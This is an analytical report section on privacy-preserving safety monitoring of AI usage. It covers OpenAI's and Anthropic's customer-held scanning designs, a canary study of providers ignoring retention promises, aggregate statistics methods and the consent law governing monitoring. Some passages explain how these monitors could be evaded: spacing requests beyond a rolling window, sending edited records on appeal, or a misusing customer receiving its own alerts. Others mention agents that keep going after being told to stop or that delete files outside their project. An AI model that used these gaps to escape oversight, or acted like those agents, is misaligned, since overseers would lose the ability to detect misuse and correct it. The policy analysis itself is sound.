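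## Monitoring that keeps the content out of the provider's hands

The retention dispute ended with OpenAI and Anthropic both offering customer-held monitoring to large customers. The provider's software scans content that the customer stores itself or encrypts with its own keys. The two systems differ in how much the provider learns when the software finds something.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

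A request first goes through the automated checks that OpenAI already runs under zero data retention (ZDR), which look at one interaction at a time. According to OpenAI's description in August, the content is then stored either on infrastructure the customer controls or in encrypted form on OpenAI's servers, with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. OpenAI was still developing the second option at the time.

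Automated systems next analyze related interactions together to detect people who keep probing the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. They can also detect agents that continue after a user tells them to stop.

If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity, and uses these to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it in its own records. To appeal, it can send OpenAI whatever supports its case. OpenAI's staff can't open the flagged content, so if the customer sends nothing, they have only the category and severity.

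OpenAI's developer guide lists two versions of this system and a third arrangement that allows people to read flagged content:

| Arrangement | What OpenAI's systems work on | Review by OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Content in storage the customer controls | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
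| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag, which OpenAI may keep | Yes |

Customers can't freely choose among these, because OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for a particular model and customer and apply one of the other two. The guide limits Safety Retention to cases of severe risk but sets no such condition for Private Retention, so OpenAI could store a customer's content even if the customer has done nothing suspicious. The guide also doesn't mention customer-held keys for those logs, although the August announcement promised them for content that OpenAI stores.

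Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the data but its staff don't look at it. For some endpoints, OpenAI may keep only flagged content and a sample of requests. This reduces the amount of stored data but could leave gaps in the history the software needs.

Under both Zero Data Retention (ZDR) and Private Retention, OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because American law requires it to report apparent cases. The exception is narrow, but it already lets staff see some content, and a new law could widen the exception.

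### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system puts the monitored content in the customer's own cloud account, for example in an Amazon S3 bucket. The customer sets the access rules, keeps the audit log and can encrypt the data with its own keys. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the data is transferred.

Anthropic's software then analyses a rolling window of traffic, adding new requests as the oldest drop out. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. Help Net Security pointed out in September that Anthropic hadn't given the length of the window. If it were seven days, someone who made one suspicious request every eight days would never have two in it at once.

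When the software detects a pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case. The customer's security staff can fetch it from their storage or through an API and load it into their existing alert-tracking software. The record contains no prompts or responses, so an investigator has to find the sessions in the company's own logs. According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to the customer. The announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a signal like the one OpenAI receives.

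Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate choices, and each is off until the customer turns it on. A company could therefore hold its own logs and still allow Anthropic's reviewers to read flagged sessions.

Anthropic runs the scanning on its own platform, including the version sold through AWS. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards. For customers without an exemption, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that its own staff may review retained Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic that classifiers flag, and that AWS doesn't share the content with the model's maker. If someone spread an attack over Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company would have only part of the evidence.

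Customers also lose some features under this arrangement. Anthropic promised that the arrangement wouldn't change model behaviour, API prices or rate limits, but according to its documentation, customers can't run batch jobs or sessions in Anthropic's hosted agent service. On the most capable models, customers that use their own key also lose structured outputs, which force the model to answer in a fixed format.

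The two systems compare as follows:

| | Private Safety Processing (with ZDR) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (all three controls on) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's cloud account |
| Keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the software reads | Related interactions together | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the model company learns | Category and severity | No signal described in the announcement |
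| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who investigates | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the signal | The customer |
| Stated exceptions | Images of possible child abuse | Legal duties and, under Anthropic's general ZDR terms, flagged sessions |

The last exception in Anthropic's column is hard to interpret because the new system's main selling point is that Anthropic doesn't hold the content, yet Anthropic's documentation doesn't exempt the system from its usual rule on keeping flagged sessions. A customer would be wise to settle in its contract whether that rule applies.

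### The provider's software still reads everything

Software has to decrypt a session before scanning it. The customer's key protects the stored copy from a thief or a curious employee, but the provider writes the scanner, and both the scanner and the model need plain text to work. Customer-held storage changes what is kept after the model answers and who can open it, but the provider's computers still process every word.

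The provider also decides what the scanner reports. A policy change or court order could cause a scanner that now returns a category and severity to start returning excerpts. The customer's audit log would still show that the scanner had read the records, but not necessarily what it had sent out.

A provider can run the scanner in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that this is meant to keep the data from the provider even if the provider has full administrative control of the server. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the program it is running. The customer's system compares this with the fingerprint of an inspected version and releases the decryption key only if they match.

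This setup lets the customer check part of what it would otherwise have to take on trust. Neither company's announcement commits to using it, but OpenAI is clearly interested. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, recommends these methods in a talk. Tetali also lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

Changing a single detection rule changes the program's fingerprint, so someone has to inspect the new version before customers release their keys, which slows the provider's response to a new kind of attack. Misusers can read the rules if the inspectors publish them, but customers have to trust the inspectors if the rules stay secret.

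### When the customer is the suspect

Customer-held monitoring works best against a thief with a stolen key or an employee acting alone, because the customer wants to catch both. It works badly when the customer itself is misusing the model or earns money from someone who is. For example, if the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude had been the customer under Anthropic's design, the alerts about its users would have gone to the people running it. Anthropic's main protection is deciding which customers are eligible.

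OpenAI's signal helps here because the company can act on it without the customer's cooperation. But a category and a severity are weak evidence for closing an account. Suppose OpenAI receives severe alerts about 100 accounts, and only five are being misused. If it closed all 100, it would be wrong about 95 of them. If it first asked each customer for an explanation, and 90% of the honest customers but none of the misusers sent convincing records, about ten honest customers and five misusers would remain under suspicion.

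A third of the remaining alerts would then be real, up from a twentieth at the start. These figures are invented, but appeals could plausibly rule out many of the false alerts that providers elsewhere rule out by reading the content. However, the ten honest customers who sent nothing would probably include law firms and hospitals, which have the strictest duties of confidentiality and were the reason for building the system.

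A misuser could also send edited records. The provider could detect this without holding the content by keeping a hash of each session, which wouldn't match the records if anyone had altered the text.

False alarms are harder to measure under these designs. Uber's analysts could look at what had happened, so Uber learned that only 34% of the alerts reaching them were real problems. A model provider can calculate that share only if customers report back. It could ask for a one-word verdict on each alert, which should work for stolen keys but not for a customer's own misuse, since that customer would call every alert false. Anthropic has also promised not to use the content to train its classifiers, so it can't easily correct whatever causes the mistakes.

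Customer-held storage also makes it harder to compare customers. Anthropic found its largest distillation case by connecting thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the content sits in separate stores under separate keys, the provider can still compare billing details, network addresses and alert categories. But it can't search every store for the same unusual prompt unless its software carries something derived from the content from one store to another. That could be a hash of the prompt, though someone misusing the service could defeat an exact hash by changing one word.

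### What Dragos found by planting secrets in prompts

Under any of these arrangements, the customer relies on companies to delete data as promised. In November 2026 the security company Dragos published *Three breaches, endless leaks*, a test of such promises by its head of research, HD Moore. Moore (2026) reported planting traceable secrets in two million prompts and finding that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings had been ignored.

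*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) followed about 2,000 routes between customers and models. Each prompt contained a web address and a set of fake Amazon keys that appeared nowhere else. The keys led to an empty account. If anyone visited the address or tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person or program had read and which route the prompt had taken.

None of the three breached providers knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that the earliest intrusion went back to mid-July. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the news site anoni.net, gives the fullest account of the thefts. At one provider, intruders took every request the researchers sent during several short periods, and someone tested some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data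 retention (ZDR). Deleting a prompt after answering it can't protect it from an intruder who copies it as it arrives.

Other companies seem to have ignored the settings without any break-in. One Chinese AI lab, which the article doesn't name, extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did the same with about two-thirds of the prompts marked for ZDR or for no data collection.

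The model maker MiniMax explained its own case on 24 November. Its security monitoring had taken web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some that customers had marked for zero data retention (ZDR), stored them in a security log and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax turned this off on the routes it had identified and deleted the addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no disclosure to outsiders apart from those visits. The case suggests that a provider can break a retention promise while doing work it regards as protective.

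Many of the requests MiniMax receives come through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies that run models. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero data retention (ZDR) list. It removed some of those endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 isn't a count of proven violations.

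The study is fairly weak evidence about a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the worst behaviour happened in marketplaces where the cheapest seller wins each request and can log it. Several companies may handle one prompt, and each sees all of it. McDaniel, whose employer sells a tool that keeps secrets out of prompts, argues that a privacy setting binds only the first of these companies. Dragos considers direct purchase the least exposed option, but in its tests some large American providers fetched the planted addresses again after a request had ended.

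Planted secrets can prove that someone read a prompt but not that a provider deleted it, because a provider that stores everything and never uses the secrets looks the same as one that stores nothing. Customers could still plant secrets in their own monitored sessions, as Dragos recommends for developers generally. They would then get a warning if an intruder used one, which most customers can't get through a contract.

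### Statistics without transcripts

If a provider needs only totals, it can avoid showing transcripts to staff, and sometimes avoid collecting them at all.

Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, does the first of these. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and the model writes a title and description for each. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and the model checks the remaining descriptions for private details before an analyst sees them. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

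Clio can find new behaviours because nobody has to name them in advance. It revealed a network of accounts generating search-engine spam from similar prompts, even though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. To remove the network, Anthropic had to trace the cluster of conversations back to the accounts, which Clio's ordinary view doesn't allow.

The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare failures. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a fault affecting 25 accounts could never form a cluster of its own. Clio also has to read the conversations, and Anthropic excluded customers with zero data retention agreements from it.

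Counters on the user's machine, like those in Go's telemetry, keep the text away from the provider, but each report still reveals one machine's counts. Split-trust aggregation hides those counts too. In Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, each machine splits its number into random pieces and sends one piece to each of two or more servers run by different organisations.

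Suppose three machines want to report 1, 0 and 1 to two servers, using arithmetic that starts again from zero at 1,000. Each machine picks a random first piece and chooses the second so that the two add up to its number:

| Machine | Its count | Piece for server A | Piece for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 417 | 584 |
| Second | 0 | 902 | 98 |
| Third | 1 | 36 | 965 |
| Total | 2 | 355 | 647 |

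Each server sees only random-looking numbers. The servers' totals add up to 1,002, which wraps round to 2, the correct answer. Each machine also sends a proof that its number is in the allowed range, so one machine can't add a million to the total. The proof can't show that the number is true, so a misuser could still report 0. The numbers stay private as long as at least one server is honest, but a single dishonest server can corrupt the total.

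An exact total can still give someone away. If a provider publishes a total for 40 companies one week and for the same 40 plus a new one the next, the difference may reveal the newcomer's count. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise. A method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one user's data, and any set of results *S*,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

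ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, and the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4, to a count of users.

The accuracy of the count depends heavily on where the noise is added. Suppose 25 of 50,000 users have had an agent delete files outside its project. If the noise is added to the total, the provider will usually get an answer between about 22 and 28. If each machine randomises its own yes or no before sending it, users don't have to trust any server, but the combined noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 215, too large for the provider to detect the 25 cases. Split-trust servers can add the noise jointly and come close to the accuracy of adding it to the total, without any one of them seeing an individual's answer.

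The protection also weakens with each total the provider releases. In the worst case, 52 weekly totals at ε = 1 add up to ε = 52, which guarantees practically no privacy. To keep that sum within ε = 1 for the year, the provider would have to add noise of about 74 to each weekly total, again far more than the 25 users it wants to count.

| Method | Can it find a new behaviour? | Can it estimate a rate? | Can it identify an account? |
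|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Yes, if enough accounts share it | Roughly | Only if staff can trace clusters back |
| Counters kept on the user's machine | No | Yes, if those taking part are typical | Not if reports carry no ID |
| Split-trust aggregation | No | Yes, with the same condition | No, unless the servers collude |
| Differential privacy | Rarely, if few people show it | Yes, if the count is well above the noise | No, by design |
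| Customer-held monitoring | Yes, but the customer sees the details | Only from alerts that customers confirm | Yes |

Differential privacy can't be used to catch a particular person misusing an agent, because by definition the results must be almost the same whether or not that person's data is included. A provider can use statistical methods to measure how often agents delete files without collecting the transcripts, but to investigate a suspected attacker, it needs records that can be traced to an account.

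### Whether these designs replace consent

Customer-held monitoring is much easier for a bank to agree to. The bank doesn't have to tell its clients that another company is storing their data, and its own cleared staff do the reviewing. But it still has to pay storage fees, lose some features and spend time on alerts, and software it didn't write still reads its sessions and may report on them. Those are reasons for the provider to ask permission, even if more customers will now say yes.

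Both companies offer the private version only to customers who apply for it. If these designs were meant to justify monitoring without consent, that version would be a natural default for every business with a cloud account to store the logs in.

The case for skipping consent is strongest for differentially private totals, which are designed so that taking part can make only a small difference to what anyone learns about a user. Some developers would still object to their machine sending anything they hadn't agreed to, as many did to Cox's plan for Go. A mathematical guarantee about what a report reveals wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the machine reporting at all.

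## Whose consent counts, and when monitoring may go ahead without it

A coding session can contain data about many people who have never used the tool. Suppose a developer at an insurance company asks an agent to find out why a claims import keeps failing. The agent reads the import script, whose version history names the colleagues who wrote it. It also opens a test file of 40 real claims, which include names, addresses and injuries. If the agent goes wrong, it could email the claimants or flood a hospital's server with requests.

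| Party | What the session may hold about them | Their say over monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Questions, mistakes, working hours | A setting, if the employer allows it |
| The employer | Source code, plans, passwords | The contract and the administrator's settings |
| Colleagues | Names, comments, messages | Usually none |
| The claimants | Names, addresses, injuries | Usually none |
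| Outsiders the agent could harm | Often nothing until the harm happens | None |

The developer can agree to share their own questions, but can't consent for a claimant to let an AI company store a record of the claimant's injury. The employer has more authority, because it owns the code and signs the contract, but it can't consent for the claimants either. Asking everyone isn't practical. If the developer and the 40 claimants each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 41 would agree is about 1.3%.

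A developer's refusal also affects other people. If the developer turns monitoring off, the claimants' details stay out of a safety log, which the claimants would probably welcome. But the hospital loses a protection it didn't know it had. Nobody could have asked for the hospital's consent beforehand, because nobody knows which outsider an agent will harm.

In practice, contracts mostly determine whose consent counts. For example, an American hospital can sign a healthcare addendum with OpenAI. Patients don't sign it, but it lets the hospital send their records through the eligible parts of OpenAI's API, even under arrangements that let OpenAI retain content.

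### Consent and legitimate interests under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The leading case on defaults is Planet49, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2019. The company Planet49 ran an online lottery with a pre-ticked box that let an advertising partner store cookies (small files that websites use to recognise visitors) on entrants' devices. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent, since an entrant might not have read the accompanying text or even noticed the box.

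Opt-out monitoring therefore can't rest on consent in the EU, even if a company announces it clearly. Mandatory monitoring can't easily rest on consent either, because it is hard to call consent free if refusing means losing the product. People can also withdraw consent at any time, so a misuser could do so just before an attack.

Consent must also be specific to a purpose. Anthropic's 2025 training setting fits that requirement poorly because it covered both detecting harmful content and improving Claude's coding.

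Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. The most relevant alternative is legitimate interests. A company relying on it must identify a lawful interest, its own or someone else's, and show that it needs the data to pursue that interest. It must then weigh the interest against the rights of the people the data is about. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests, and protecting an outsider from attack should count too.

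Showing that the data is necessary may have become harder in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic can now scan content that the customer holds. This weakens a provider's case for keeping its own copy, at least for customers able to use such a system. The balance also depends on what people reasonably expect. A developer might expect an AI company to check for abuse, but a person who once made an insurance claim for a broken leg has probably never heard of the company.

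The rules are stricter for health data. De Man and colleagues explain that a company needs both an ordinary legal ground and a condition from a separate list. That list has no general entry for keeping a service secure, so legitimate interests alone wouldn't let a provider keep details of the claimants' injuries in its safety log.

Anyone whose data a company uses on this ground can object for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh theirs. A developer who maintains software for a women's refuge might succeed, while a suspected attacker probably wouldn't. But colleagues and claimants can't object to monitoring they don't know about.

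The main consent regimes correspond to the GDPR roughly as follows:

| Regime | Likely legal ground | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in or active choice | Consent | Refuse, or withdraw later |
| Opt-out | Legitimate interests | Object, and the provider stops |
| Mandatory monitoring | Legitimate interests, or a legal duty | Object if the ground is legitimate interests, though the provider may refuse |

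While the provider handles data on a business customer's instructions, the customer is mainly responsible for having a legal ground. Once the provider uses the data for its own purposes, such as deciding whom to ban, it needs its own legal ground for that use.

### Data on the user's own device

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for storing or reading information on someone's device, unless doing so is needed to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. It has no exception for legitimate interests. The court in Planet49 ruled that the requirement applies whether or not the information is personal data.

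When a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, opening the file is part of the service they requested. Sending a weekly count of failed builds from the developer's machine isn't necessary for that service, so it would normally need consent, even if the count revealed nothing about anyone. Yet once a whole prompt has reached the provider's server, the provider may be able to scan it without consent, on the ground of legitimate interests. The law can therefore be stricter about harmless telemetry than about reading someone's source code. This makes some sense if the law aims to protect the device, but whether consent is required is a poor guide to how intrusive the monitoring is.

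In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the device rule as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the rules on device access involving personal data would move into the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the Council removed the two proposed GDPR articles and listed six purposes for which cookies would not need consent. Under the Council's version, a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again.

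None of this was law in October. The European Parliament hadn't agreed its position, and negotiations couldn't begin until it did.

The wording of the proposed security exemption could affect which monitoring of agents needs consent. A Council of the EU working paper discussed an exemption for maintaining or restoring "the security of a service or the terminal equipment". White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the October text as covering the security of the user's device. Stopping an agent from wiping a developer's disk protects the device, but a provider might still need consent to collect data from the device to stop the developer from attacking a hospital, because that doesn't protect the device.

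### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for most high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't a high-risk system.

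The EU AI Act places different duties on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce serious risks from their models, track serious incidents, and report them without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Act covers providers outside the EU that sell into it.

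A serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment. An agent that disabled a hospital's systems would almost certainly qualify. Losing a small company's production database might count as serious harm to property, but a regulator could reasonably decide that it wasn't serious enough.

These duties give providers a reason to monitor, but they don't determine what providers may collect. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but kept a clause that leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive unaffected, with two narrow exceptions. A provider that wants to keep every prompt for 30 days still has to show that it needs them. Its duty to track incidents would help its case, but a regulator could ask whether customers' incident reports and short-lived automated checks would be enough.

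### Employees and the employer's logs

European data protection authorities have long held that employees can rarely give free consent to their employer, because refusing could harm them at work. A company that installs a monitored coding agent will therefore usually need another legal ground, and it has to tell staff what it collects. In Bărbulescu v Romania (2017), an employer had dismissed a man after reading his messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

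Customer-held monitoring makes this more pressing because the alerts go to the employer's security team. A developer worried about being dismissed may care most about what their employer sees. An employee who asks an agent about unpaid overtime, or whether a company practice is legal, might well prefer the question to be seen by a stranger at an AI company than by their employer.

Employees can use GDPR access requests to find out what their employer has recorded about them. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers used these requests to defend their rights as workers. The article reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's omnibus proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The institute represents workers' interests, but access requests are one of the few checks a monitored employee can use on their own.

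Under the main US federal wiretap law, a private party can generally record a communication if one participant agrees, but California generally requires everyone's agreement when the communication is confidential. In Ambriz v Google (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued, alleging that Google had listened in through its AI customer-service software. A federal court in California let the case go ahead because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models, whether or not it had done so.

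That reasoning could matter for an AI company that monitors conversations inside another firm's product. It would help the insurance claimants less, because wiretap laws protect communications in transit, and the claimants' details were stored in a file.

### The public health argument

The best-developed case for monitoring people without asking them comes from public health. In its 17 ethical guidelines on disease surveillance, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) concludes that people have an obligation to contribute when a system needs complete data and protects the people in it, and that "informed consent is not ethically required" in such cases. It reasons that everyone benefits from the system, so everyone owes something in return.

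Applied to AI agents, the argument runs:

1. Monitoring protects people from serious harm that others could cause them.
2. It can't do so if the data leaves out everyone who would refuse.
3. It intrudes as little as possible, and its benefits are in proportion to its risks.
4. An accountable body oversees it.
5. Monitoring may therefore go ahead without consent.

Serious harm to others is easiest to show for misuse and for agents that could damage outside systems. When an agent exaggerates what it has finished, the loss usually falls on the developer's own company, which can choose to run that risk. But disease surveillance also covers some conditions that don't endanger others. Cancer registries, for example, record patients so that health services can direct resources where people need them. A provider could argue that counting ordinary agent failures similarly serves everyone who relies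 on agents.

But that defence comes with an obligation to publish. WHO warns that people who collect health data and don't share the results might rightly be accused of exploiting those they collected it from. The cancer registry isn't a good precedent for a provider that measures how often its agent misbehaves but doesn't publish the figure, because that provider has built a product-testing system.

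Complete data matters most for catching misusers and least for discovering a new kind of failure. In public health, WHO similarly accepts that a passive system without names or confirmed cases is often good enough for tracking seasonal flu, even though active surveillance would be more accurate. The claim that incomplete data is useless therefore needs separate evidence for each use.

Intrusion is harder to limit in agent monitoring than in disease reporting. A doctor can report a measles case by filling in a few set fields and leave out everything else about the patient, but a provider monitoring a coding session can't leave out the code, because evidence of an attack may be in any line of it. The provider can still limit the intrusion by deleting sessions quickly and having people read only what software flags.

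WHO accepts the use of names when a system has to link records about the same person or trace contacts. Misuse monitoring needs account identifiers for the same reason. Some countries first recorded HIV cases by code instead of name, but stopped because the data wasn't reliable enough. Encryption has since created new options, and WHO wants public discussion of the trade-off to continue as the technology changes. Customer-held monitoring raises the same issue for AI providers, since the least intrusive method in 2024 may no longer be the least intrusive in 2026.

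### Oversight of a company that profits from the data

Accountable oversight is the weakest premise when applied to a private company. In WHO's account, governments set priorities openly, explain who will use the data and how, and give citizens some recourse if the system breaks legal or ethical standards. An AI provider usually writes its own rules, runs the classifier that applies them and decides appeals. Courts and data protection authorities can intervene, but mostly after someone complains.

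Profit gives the provider two incentives that are weaker for a health department. The provider benefits from keeping more sessions than safety requires, because they are valuable for training models and planning products. It could also lose sales if it published a high rate of misbehaviour. WHO describes a related problem in health, where tying funding to targets puts pressure on staff to produce the figures that funders want. A provider that publishes its own failure rate faces similar pressure, and outsiders without access to the sessions would struggle to detect whether the rate had been distorted.

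Private monitoring can still be justified. Private companies already carry out some public health surveillance under contract, although WHO is concerned that governments may lose control of the data. But because a provider has a profit motive, it needs stronger safeguards than a health department does. WHO says that starting to use surveillance data for commercial or security purposes may need ethical scrutiny. By that standard, a company that collected sessions for safety and later trained a commercial product on them would need new approval from outside the company.

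The comparison is also weaker when monitoring leads to punishment. WHO opposes sharing identifiable data with agencies likely to act against the people it identifies, and usually wants legal due process before police or security services get access. It describes as unacceptable a system that routinely led to the dismissal of workers with silicosis, a lung disease. Misuse monitoring is meant to act against individuals, by closing their accounts and sometimes by telling the authorities. The public health argument therefore supports counting agent failures more strongly than catching misusers, even though misuse causes the more obvious harm to others.

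Anti-money-laundering law is a closer precedent for catching people who misuse AI. Banks in many countries must monitor transactions without their customers' consent and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Legislatures imposed that duty and public regulators supervise it, so banks don't decide alone what justifies the intrusion. The system has drawbacks, including that some honest customers lose their accounts, but it shows that for-profit companies can monitor people without consent under public rules. AI providers have so far written most of their monitoring rules themselves.

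### The Dutch waiver for selective samples

Dutch rules on health research address consent bias directly. Under the code of conduct that de Man and colleagues describe, researchers normally need consent before they can use pseudonymised patient records, in which a code replaces the name. They can do without it in three situations:

- Asking would be unreasonable or too great a burden on the patient, for example because the patient is terminally ill.
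- The health care provider can't reasonably ask, for example because the group is too large.
- Asking would produce a low or selective response that the researchers couldn't correct for.

Even then, the research must be in the public interest and the researchers must have safeguards in place. They also can't use the records of patients who have objected, so the waiver in effect replaces opt-in with opt-out.

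The code has no authority over an AI company checking for misuse, but its reasoning suits a provider that wants to measure how often agents misbehave. The provider would first have to show that its opt-in sample was skewed and that weighting couldn't correct it. It could do this by comparing the rate of misbehavior in opt-in sessions with the rate in a small, nearly complete sample. The provider would leave developers who objected out of the data, so some bias would remain.

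Two of the conditions would be hard for a provider to meet. It is doubtful whether a measurement that only the company sees serves the public interest. Pseudonymising a session is much harder than removing a name from a medical record, because the code may identify the company and the comments may identify the developer.

The waiver helps little with misuse, because an attacker could simply object.

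### Objections from autonomy and chilling effects

Some people object to monitoring even when it is accurate, secure and useful. They hold that watching people without their agreement wrongs them, even if no one misuses the record. Better encryption doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't give people a say in whether they are watched.

The usual reply is that autonomy covers a person's own affairs, and an attack on a hospital isn't one of them. The hospital's patients have autonomy too, and they never agreed to bear the risk. This is a good reply where monitoring protects outsiders, but it doesn't justify collecting data to improve a product or to protect developers from losses they would rather risk.

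Even where individuals can't refuse, WHO wants officials to consult the people affected beforehand and explain what they collect and why. An AI provider could do the same, but it would have to consult developers in small firms and people named in customers' files, as well as large companies like those Anthropic consulted in 2026.

Monitoring can also discourage lawful behaviour. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, so the fall suggests some people avoided them for fear of how it would look. The comparison with AI monitoring has limits, because a government can arrest people, while an AI company mostly closes accounts. But a prompt can reveal more than a page view, and a developer may depend on the account for work.

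A provider could reduce this effect by giving users a fair way to appeal and by describing the broad subjects that lead to human review, without revealing how its classifiers work. It is unclear how many people would then feel free to ask, since no one knows how much monitoring changes what developers ask of agents.

### New purposes and dependent users

The objection with the most direct evidence is that data collected for one purpose tends to get used for others. GitHub turned a setting for product improvement into permission to train models, and a court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted. Neither case began with safety monitoring, but a safety log holds the same kind of material and would be just as useful to a product team or a litigant.

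Changes in the law can also permit new uses. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises the Council's omnibus position for weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training. According to White, the Council also added safeguards and clarified the legal ground for using such data. Both can be true, since a new permission can come with conditions. Even so, a developer may accept monitoring under one set of rules and later find that different rules apply to the data.

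Binding limits are a better reply than promises of good intentions. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, wants any consent-free security exemption for device access to come with short retention, strict purpose limits and explicit bans on reuse. It would also ban persistent identifiers under the exemption, which would make it hard to link an attacker's sessions through device data, though a provider could still link them through the account. Deletion is the strongest of these limits, because nobody can train on or subpoena data that no longer exists. But it also reduces safety, because the provider can't recheck old sessions with a better classifier.

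The last objection is that mandatory monitoring weighs most on the people least able to negotiate or go elsewhere. A freelance developer whose clients all expect fast AI-assisted work can't realistically refuse a leading tool's terms, and an employee often can't refuse the employer's. Consumers got none of the concessions that banks won in 2026.

A defender can answer that these people also have the most to gain from monitoring. A freelancer has no security team to notice a stolen key, and an agent that destroys a client's data could end their business. This is often true, but people who depend on a provider have little power to make it use the monitoring for their benefit.

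The same imbalance weakens the case for relying on consent. If an employee agrees because refusing would look suspicious, the agreement protects nobody. Limits on what a provider may keep, for how long, and who may read it apply whether or not a person consents. They also cover colleagues, claimants and outsiders who are never asked for consent.

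## Choices between opt-in and opt-out

A provider has several options between leaving monitoring off and making it compulsory. It can require users to say yes or no to monitoring, pay them to share their data, or audit a small random sample of all sessions. It can also ask separately about each use of the data, monitor the most dangerous agents more strictly, or exempt customers it has vetted.

### Making people answer

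The best evidence on active choice comes from pension saving. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a large American financial firm. Until November 1997, the firm required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. It then switched to a telephone system in which new employees joined only if they called. Three months after starting work, 69% of those who had to answer had joined, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under opt-in. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

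The study compared people hired in different years, so it can't rule out other causes. It also couldn't separate the effect of having to answer from the effect of replacing paper with a telephone. But the firm made the plan more attractive at the same time. That should have raised enrolment in the later group, which didn't have to answer, so the true effect may be larger than 28 points.

Only 5% of new employees failed to return the form, although the firm did not penalize those who ignored it. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and the personnel department sent reminders. A coding tool could likewise put the consent question in its set-up screens, next to the sign-in.

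Lin and Strulov-Shlain tested active choice in an experiment on selling Facebook data, where one group saw no preselected answer. Compared with people under opt-out, this group wanted 11.8% more for their data, and people under opt-in wanted 22.1% more. Active choice fell about halfway between the two defaults, whereas in the original survey and organ-donation experiments its results had been close to those of opt-out.

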